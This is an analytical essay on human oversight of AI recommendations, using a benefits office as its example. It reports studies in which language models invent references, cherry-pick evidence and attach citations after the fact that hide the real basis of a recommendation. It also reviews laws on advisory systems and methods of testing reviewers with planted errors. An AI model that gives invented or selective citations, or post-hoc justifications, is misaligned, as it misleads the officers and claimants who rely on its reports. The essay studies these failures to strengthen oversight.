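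Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references from nine chat assistants for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4. ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.23, Gemini 2.5 3.19 and Qwen3 2.27. These scores reflect whether the source was factually sound, so they can't be converted into precision. Qwen's references scored lowest for accuracy and relevance but second-highest for authority. Invented references may be part of the reason, because Ouyang and Narechania gave them the minimum for accuracy and relevance but judged their authority from the printed details, which could include the name of a respected journal.

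In medicine, the SourceCheckup study tested whether cited sources supported the statements in models' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved sources before answering.

A benefits office's system would work from a fixed file rather than the open web, which may make its citations more reliable. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes, such as an unsupported statement or a lost citation, in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that condensed all of a search's results at once made mistakes in 62%. An AI model classified the mistakes and matched people's labels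 on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. A system that summarises each medical letter separately should be easier to check than one that condenses forty pages into one paragraph.

### How a reviewer could notice each failure

Some citation failures are visible as soon as the officer clicks, while others leave no trace in the source.

| Failure | Example | How the officer could notice |
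| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead or invented source | A link to a letter that isn't in the file | Open the link and search for the letter |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | A claim about walking that cites an eye test | Read the passage |
| Passage out of context | "Can walk 200 metres", cut from a sentence that continues "on a good day, with a frame" | Read the surrounding text |
| Outdated source | A letter written before the claimant's stroke | Check the date and look for newer letters |
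| Citation added afterwards | The system recommends refusal because similar claims usually failed, then finds a sentence that fits | Nothing in the file would reveal it |

When a cited link fails to open, a reader can't tell whether the page was removed or never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to separate the two cases by looking up failed links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across ten models and research agents, the share of links that failed to open ranged from 5.4% (GPT-4.1) to 18.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research). The share that failed and had no archived copy, which they count as invented, ranged from 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research). They call their estimates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never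 saved would also count as invented.

On a second set of questions, the share of links that didn't open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

A word-for-word quotation can still mislead. Hirsch and colleagues tested whether the full document still supported each extracted snippet. They found that 3.8% of snippets in AI-Q and 6.4% in another system, MS-Agent, failed this test because the extraction had removed important context. An officer who saw only the quoted words would not know that context was missing.

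Outdated sources are harder to notice because the passage can be genuine and support the claim. One expert in the FAccT audit noticed that an answer was based on Windows 10 after newer versions had replaced it. Spotting this required knowledge from outside the source. In Ouyang and Narechania's ratings, timeliness varied more than accuracy, ranging from 3.39 out of 4 for ChatGPT to 1.76 for Hunyuan-TurboS.

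A citation added after the answer, as GopherCite's quotations were, may pass every check against its source without explaining why the system recommended refusal. For example, a sentence about walking 200 metres might justify the refusal but have played no part in producing it.

### What the citations leave out

The hardest error to catch from citations is an omission. Suppose a claimant's file contains four documents about mobility, and the system recommends refusal.

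| Date | Document | Finding | Cited? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | GP's letter | Walks 200 metres unaided | Yes |
| April | Physiotherapist's note | Climbs one flight of stairs with a handrail | Yes |
| June | Hospital letter | Fell at home and now uses a frame | No |
| August | GP's letter | Has to stop after about 30 metres | No |

According to the system's summary, the GP found in March that the claimant could walk 200 metres unaided, and the physiotherapist found in April that the claimant could climb a flight of stairs. Both claims are true. Citation recall and precision are both 100%, and an officer who reads the March letter and the April note in full will find no error. The refusal is still probably wrong, but the officer can discover that only by opening a document the system didn't cite.

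Selection also weakens the evidence the officer does see. Suppose a letter about someone who doesn't qualify has an 80% chance of containing a sentence that supports refusal. For someone who does qualify, the chance is 20%, because even people with severe conditions have good days. The officer starts by thinking refusal is as likely to be right as wrong. If they pick one letter at random and find such a sentence, the probability that refusal is right rises to 80%.

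Now suppose the system searches five letters for a sentence that supports refusal. It will find one in almost every file of a person who doesn't qualify, but also in 67% of the files of people who do (1 − 0.8⁵, if the letters vary independently). Finding the sentence then raises the probability that the person doesn't qualify to only 60%, or 53% with ten letters. A single supporting quotation is therefore weaker evidence in a longer file, unless the officer knows that the system also looked for opposing evidence.

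Real systems do select evidence in this way. In the FAccT audit, 19 of the 21 experts complained of cherry-picking. One said that a source "actually has both pros and cons" but the answer had used only the arguments that suited the question. *DeepTRACE* found that the research modes gave only one side in 55% (GPT-5) to 95% (Copilot) of their answers to debate questions. The wording of the questions explains some of this, since a question such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels asks for one side. But an officer who asks for evidence that a claimant can work is also asking for one side.

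*DeepTRACE* also scores "citation thoroughness", the share of all supporting links between sources and statements that the answer cites. But a system could score 100% by citing every letter that supports its claims and still ignore every letter that counts against them.

### Invented references that passed expert readers

Academic papers offer a good test of whether experts notice invented sources, because readers can usually look up a reference. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, language models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied, depending on the model and the task. To examine how many invented references reached the scientific literature, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They compared the share without a match to the share before language models became common,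 which is meant to exclude ordinary typing errors and obscure sources from the count.

Four large collections of papers gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. By August, models had invented about 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities.

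An estimated 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv got past its moderators. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they may have stopped the other 21% or so only by rejecting weak papers. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and report that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Some of these may have been real works missing from the databases, which an editor would have had no reason to remove.

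Conferences have found invented references in papers that specialists had already approved:

- GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 53 affected papers, each of which three to five experts had reviewed. GPTZero, which makes the checking tool, puts the number at 51.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half were at a single conference, EMNLP 2025.
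- The programme chairs of ACL 2026, another computational linguistics conference, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature. They rejected these papers shortly before publication.
- At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in those of 2026.

These counts don't show what share of invented references reviewers catch, because they leave out the ones reviewers stopped. The ACL chairs write that reviewers had identified many such references in other submissions, which the conference then rejected.

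Spot checks often miss false references when a paper has only a few. Suppose two of a paper's 50 references are invented, roughly the average for the affected NeurIPS papers. A reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. If three reviewers each do this independently, there is a 53% chance that all of them miss both.

Invented citations also appear in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rao and colleagues cite, a judge sanctioned a New York lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts can sanction a lawyer only when a judge or opposing lawyer notices the invented citations, so a count of sanctions can't show how many go unnoticed.

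### What automatic checkers can take over

Software is well suited to checking whether a source exists. Rao and colleagues built a tool that tests links and looks up the failures in the Wayback Machine, then let models use it to correct their own citations. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links that failed to open fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. The tool couldn't classify another 20%, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. The models also had to act on the results, but GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

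A working link or identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes invented references whose identifiers lead to unrelated papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented. A checker also has to compare the title and authors. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example of a citation that had a real title and the correct venue but listed prominent researchers who hadn't written the paper.

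Checkers also raise false alarms. In that study, people reviewed 464 suspect references and, using a cautious standard, confirmed only 30 as invented. ACL had software flag possible problems and senior committee members confirm them. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has hired GPTZero to check submissions during peer review.

Software can compare a quotation with its source word for word, but judging what the source means is harder. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a new legal tool that looks for invented cases, altered quotations and mischaracterised rulings. Filevine's chief executive says its tools perform at least as well as the leading citators, the services lawyers use to check whether later courts have undermined a case.

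Established citators are less reliable than lawyers might expect. Ambrogi cites a 2018 study of 357 instances in which at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) had marked a later court's treatment of a case as negative. All three agreed on only 53. Shepard's missed or misdescribed the treatment in 33% of instances, KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%, so a lawyer who sees no warning may still be relying on an outdated case.

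AI judges can help check whether a passage supports a claim, but in the studies above they didn't always agree with people, so an officer can't treat a pass as proof. An AI judge that is given only the claim and its citation also can't detect an omission. One that reads the whole file could search for contrary letters and might well find the ones from June and August. If it found nothing, the officer would need to know how often it misses such letters before relying on the result.

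## Does the law accept an advisory label, and who answers for an approved error?

An AI system that only advises often faces lighter legal rules than one that decides, and software that shows the basis of its advice can also qualify for lighter rules. EU data protection law, the EU AI Act, US medical device law and a new Californian employment law all make some version of this distinction. They differ in how much the outcome depends on what the reviewer does rather than on the advisory label.

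### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If "solely" is read literally, the benefits office could avoid the article by having an officer sign every refusal.

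The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also pointed out that its clients made the decisions.

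The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave applicants unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, wouldn't owe one because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it had never seen how the score was calculated.

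The judgment doesn't define "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court relied on the referring court's description of what lenders did. The court's reasoning also concerned a case with three parties. A benefits office that runs its own software can explain the score, so the same gap in protection doesn't arise. A claimant could still argue that the recommendation played a determining role in the refusal, but the judgment doesn't settle that.

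The court's evidence amounted to a very low override rate, which can also result when officers carefully check a reliable system. An office could also make its process look less automated by having officers reject a few recommendations at random.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract, but kept the word "solely".

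### The AI Act's narrow exemption

The difference between advising and deciding matters less under the EU AI Act. Its definition of an AI system includes software that produces recommendations, and Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, covers tools that help public authorities judge who is eligible for benefits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

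Awareness of the risk may not help reviewers much. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts missed more than half of its errors despite a warning on every display. The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That should catch more mistakes than one person would, unless both tend to miss the same ones.

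Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. Freshfields explains that a provider can declare its own system exempt if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. However, ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

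According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. A component doesn't qualify for the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider also can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding certain uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

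For the benefits office, a tool that sorts a claimant's letters by date would probably be exempt, but one that recommends refusal would not. An evidence-only tool that picks which letters the officer reads is harder to classify. Its provider could call the selection preparatory, but leaving out the letter about a fall could change the outcome. Using the tool might also count as profiling, which in EU law includes automated processing that evaluates a person's health.

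None of these high-risk rules applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the law moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

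### Software that shows doctors its reasons

US law rewards both advice and evidence. Since 2016, some software that helps clinicians make decisions has not counted as a medical device, which frees its maker from the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for devices. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
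3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The FDA issued its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. It isn't binding, but it describes what the agency expects. To meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling should explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient. In one FDA example, software suggests treatments for kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports whether any expected information was missing from the record.

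That last feature addresses a weakness of ordinary citations, which can't show what information the system never received. The FDA also asks that the inputs behind a recommendation include everything material, and that the display put the most important information first so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. In practice, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and test results can escape device regulation, but software that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours can't. The FDA argues that automation bias grows under time pressure. Cooley, a law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency supports this claim with a single conference paper from 2004. Newer evidence partly supports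 the FDA, since time pressure made the pathologists' AI-related errors larger, though not more frequent.

The guidance relaxed another safeguard. According to Cooley, in the 2022 version the FDA expected software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA still holds that software that gives a specific directive fails the third criterion, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. Relaxing the safeguard may matter little, since a list of possible answers didn't stop people from adopting an AI's errors in the experiments described earlier. But which options the software rates as appropriate now helps determine whether the doctor sees any alternatives.

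Whether software is legally a device depends on what it is intended to make possible. The FDA notes that a developer may need to test whether clinicians can use the display, but the software doesn't become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading its basis.

### Corroborating a dismissal in California

The power to override an automated decision proves little on its own about human control. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon responded that supervisors could override the process. In about a year, the company dismissed roughly 300 workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff. Neither the letter nor the response shows how often supervisors intervened.

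California's SB 947, signed by the governor on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (text available through CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. If the person does corroborate it, the employee receives a notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

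Corroboration may come from personnel files, witness interviews or an employee's work, but it may also come from the data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system flags 100 workers because their scanners were idle for too long, and ten of those scanners were broken. A manager who rereads the scanner logs will confirm all 100 cases, while one who talks to the workers might find the ten mistakes. Both have corroborated the output under a plain reading of the law. A stricter earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

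Much also depends on the word "primarily", which the law doesn't define. In *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, Fisher Phillips complained that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, gave no clear guidance on where "primarily" ends and "solely" begins. Where "primarily" begins matters just as much, because an employer that treats the score as one factor among several owes neither corroboration nor a notice. A manager could believe in good faith that the score was only one factor and be wrong. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial didn't mention the AI when they justified their choices, although it had strongly influenced them.

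SB 947 partly compensates by putting the burden of proof on the employer. In a case over the review rules, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives employers a reason to keep records. The penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages. SmarterArticles quotes the law professor Robin Feldman as observing that workers can't sue under the law themselves, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

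### What each rule accepts as proof of review

| Rule | How an organisation gets lighter treatment | What serves as proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | A person takes part in the decision | The outcome doesn't follow the score too closely, under the SCHUFA judgment |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | The system doesn't materially influence decisions | The provider's own assessment of its system |
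| AI Act Article 14 | It doesn't, because the article covers advisory systems too | A design that lets people understand and override the output |
| US device law | Clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation | A display or label that explains the basis, and enough time to read it |
| SB 947 | A person corroborates the output, or the employer doesn't rely primarily on it | Corroboration, possibly from the system's own data |

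An officer could have good training, a clear screen with passage-level citations and full authority to refuse, and still approve everything unread. The system would satisfy Article 14's design requirements and the equivalent of the FDA's fourth criterion. The officer would not have done the corroboration SB 947 requires, but a ticked box would look the same as a real review. The SCHUFA test might expose the problem if a claimant brought a case and the court learned how rarely the officer disagreed.

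None of the five requires an organisation to report what share of planted or otherwise known errors its reviewers catch. Advisory-only designs and citations are therefore an easy way to comply, because an organisation can document both without knowing whether they work.

### The nearest human

Most of these duties fall on organisations, such as the employer or the software supplier. A reviewer can still take the blame through a disciplinary hearing, a professional sanction or a newspaper story.

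Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in SmarterArticles). One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

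The EDPS describes a similar lack of control in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Software unexpectedly pushed the planes' noses down, and the pilots struggled to override it, partly because they had received too little training and information about how it worked.

Cases chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how often it happens, and sometimes the nearest human does deserve the blame. The New York lawyer who filed a brief with invented cases, for example, could have looked them up before signing. But the benefits officer has time to open only 40 of the day's 100 passages. If 5% of the claims are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, about three of the five errors will be among the 60 that the officer can't check. Blaming the officer for those three would hide the office's decision to set a workload that left them unchecked.

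An official recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame, which seems to be part of why Kentucky's judges released more defendants. An advisory system may therefore protect its users from blame for ordinary mistakes but leave them exposed after a disaster, when investigators ask who signed off. In both cases, the people who chose the software and set the workload can escape scrutiny.

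### Is a weak reviewer better than none?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) goes further and criticises the laws themselves. Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. Green also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because they appear to solve the problem. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and win public approval before it begins.

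A named reviewer with real authority is still better than no reviewer. The reviewer will catch some errors, and claimants with a new medical letter have someone to take it to. In the CSIRO experiment, even people who saw only an AI-written explanation caught about 40% of wrong answers.

The evidence on Green's first point is mixed. Many experiments found that AI advice made people miss errors, but the CSIRO participants who read retrieved passages caught most errors, and the Dane County judge outperformed the algorithm on two measures. People can oversee AI effectively under some conditions, so Green's demand for evidence about each form of oversight is more persuasive than a general claim that oversight fails.

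The second point depends on what the office would have done without a reviewer. Suppose its system makes 20 errors in 400 cases and the reviewer catches eight. That leaves 12, which is better than 20. But if the office would otherwise have waited for a better system with only eight errors, the prospect of human review has led to four more wrong decisions. (This ignores correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.)

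Such trades are hard to count because nobody observes the system an office would have bought instead. US device law comes close to making the trade explicit. Software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations can reach patients without the FDA's premarket checks, so the clinician's review partly replaces a test of the software. If clinicians seldom do that review, patients lose the premarket checks and gain little in return.

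The reply is strongest when the reviewer has the time, evidence and authority to change the outcome. Otherwise, naming a reviewer mainly gives the claimant someone to blame. The EDPS similarly warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

### Does having to answer for errors make people check?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make when using an automated aid. Students performed a simulated flying task with an aid that monitored events for them. The aid sometimes failed to report an event or gave a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unreported events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who did not have to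 account for either.

The researchers attributed missed events to lapses in vigilance. Students who followed wrong instructions had either not considered the other instruments or believed that the aid had better judgment. So accountability seems able to reduce weak automation bias, where people don't check other information, and perhaps the strong form, where they check it and still defer to the aid.

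The result was less clear for professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of what they were told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and more careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Professionals who already expect to answer for their work may gain little from a reminder.

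Most recent experiments that raised the stakes did so with money, which is an imperfect substitute for having to explain oneself. Higher bonuses reduced overreliance in the maze tasks, where the AI's mistakes were visible, but the chance of double pay didn't stop the AI's wrong verdicts from misleading people in DeepMind's experiment. Higher stakes can motivate a reviewer to look for an error, but the reviewer also needs information on the screen that reveals it.

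They also need to believe that someone might discover their mistakes. Suppose 5% of the claims an officer reviews are wrong and each check takes 4 minutes. If every wrong approval is penalized, checking is worthwhile for the officer once the penalty is equivalent to more than 80 minutes of work (4 ÷ 0.05). If only one wrong refusal in ten leads to an appeal that reaches the officer, the penalty per discovered error has to exceed 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. Auditing more decisions would encourage checking just as a harsher penalty would, and it would also find errors that claimants never appeal.

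It also matters whom reviewers answer to. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision, and whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to go along with it. The judges who became more likely to follow advice to detain just before an election fit that pattern, since pretrial misconduct barely changed.

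If an officer answers to a manager who bought the software and counts cleared cases, the officer knows what the manager wants to hear and may respond by approving cases faster and giving better-written reasons. An auditor who samples both approvals and rejections, and asks which letters the officer read, gives the officer more reason to read them.

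## What makes reviewers catch more errors, and how can an organisation tell?

Even an officer who expects an audit may approve wrong outputs if rejecting them takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the experiment in April 2026.

### The cost of saying no

Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had chosen the figures, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make on such tables, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure in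 the statement.

They also varied three working conditions at random.

| What varied | Effect on the workers |
| --- | --- |
| Whether someone who marked a figure as wrong also had to enter the right one | They caught fewer errors and rejected fewer correct figures |
| Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong | None detected |
| Whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of £1.95 | None detected |

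Workers who had to enter the right figure were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. Since four of the seven figures were wrong, accuracy could rise only if the false rejection rate fell by more than the catch rate. The extra step made workers less willing to reject figures, whether right or wrong, so they missed more errors even though their accuracy didn't fall.

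Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting an output doesn't create extra work for the person judging it. They didn't test this. Officers might also reject more correct outputs, because they would have less reason to hesitate if a colleague made the corrections.

The bonus may have failed because it was small and only one worker in ten could win it. It may also have failed because workers didn't know the reporting rules well enough. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of those rules. A bonus won't help someone catch those errors if they don't know the rules. An office may therefore gain more from choosing reviewers who know the benefit rules than from paying bonuses for accuracy.

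The strongest predictor of performance was the workers' existing attitude to AI, which about 1,200 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, rejected more correct figures and were more accurate overall. But most of the scored figures were wrong, so a tendency to reject figures improved accuracy. Where only 5% of outputs are wrong, the same tendency could lower it, so this is weak evidence for choosing sceptics as reviewers.

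### Warnings, practice, caseloads and second readers

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. People who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong recommendations than people who learned that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to copy the AI's bias later, when they worked without the AI. But in the third experiment, people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

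A warning can therefore reduce the harm from a bad adviser without making the adviser worth using. The disease was invented, so nobody had professional knowledge to use. Doctors treating a real disease might need the warning less, or might be more likely to ignore it.

Practice on known errors has mostly been proposed rather than tested. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, suggest realistic training sessions before people use a system on real cases, and refreshers for anyone who starts to trust it too much or too little, but they tested neither. Simply seeing errors may not be enough, since three wrong figures at the start made no difference to the workers in Beck and colleagues' study. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which early failures made people follow the AI less, but note that a bad first impression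 can also make people less willing to follow good advice.

ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends manageable caseloads and adequate training but gives no evidence of how much either helps. The closest test on professionals is the pathology experiment, in which time pressure made AI-related errors larger but not more frequent.

There is better evidence on how reviewers feel about checking everything. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers (less than 15 seconds each). Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Faas and colleagues combined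 these reactions with research on job design to produce twelve considerations for oversight software, whose aims include clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI works, and contact with colleagues. These measures may make the job more bearable and keep people attentive, but the workshops didn't measure whether they help reviewers catch more errors.

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. In an earlier example, a reviewer caught 12 of 20 errors and rejected 40 of 380 correct outputs. If two such reviewers judged independently, and either could reject an output, they would catch about 17 errors but reject about 76 correct outputs.

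Real reviewers often miss the same errors, as the students who classified blood cells did. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos, first alone and then with an AI's ratings and reasons. One biology video put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI flagged the mistake. Adding another reviewer with the same background would probably have helped little.

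Adding a different kind of reviewer seems to help more than adding another of the same kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, but the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their objections. The benefits office could similarly pair an officer with a nurse instead of a second officer.

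The last remedy is to ask officers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. The ICO wants organisations to log each override and the reason for it. That produces a useful record but, like Kentucky's rule for judges, it adds work only when someone rejects the AI's advice. Asking for a reason in both cases removes this imbalance but requires more writing. No study described here tests this remedy. Officers could also repeat the AI's reasons, as the farm analysts repeated their agent's arguments. It would be harder for officers to answer from the AI's explanation alone if they were asked which letters they read and which one counted most against the decision.

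### Planting known errors

An office that adopts any of these remedies needs to know whether its reviewers now catch more errors. The most direct test is to give them work that contains known errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with working teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed the teachers student work with deliberately wrong scores, labelled at random as coming from an AI or another teacher. The study involved more than 1,300 teachers, all in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

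According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger when a harsh score carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference for scores that were too generous. A test that planted only generous scores would have missed the problem, so a benefits office should test its reviewers with both wrong refusals and wrong awards. The same researchers plan future projects on simple, low-cost remedies, according to Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026).

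An office could run its own test in six steps.

1. Collect mistakes that the system has actually made and build similar ones into copies of closed cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents make mistakes unlike those of people, so errors that a manager invents may be the wrong kind.
2. Include omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the letter about a fall. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions.
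3. Have experienced officers confirm that each planted output is wrong and that the file shows why. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's ratings but had to discard eight, because experts disagreed about the right rating or needed knowledge from outside the video.
4. Add copies of closed cases with correct outputs, and spread all the copies thinly through the normal queue. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems, used one clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. It divided 12 errors among three other copies, because a real paper seldom has so many at once.
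5. Record which passages the officer opened and what the officer decided, then calculate the catch rate and the false rejection rate.
6. Assign officers at random to different formats, such as passages alone or passages with an explanation, and compare both rates.

Someone other than the officer has to run the test, because officers can't count the errors they didn't notice. In Gaube and colleagues' proposed framework, the officer's own checks are "real-time" oversight. Planting errors is part of "systemic" oversight, in which someone looks across many cases and can change the software, the staffing or the task. The framework also has a separate "compliance" layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties.

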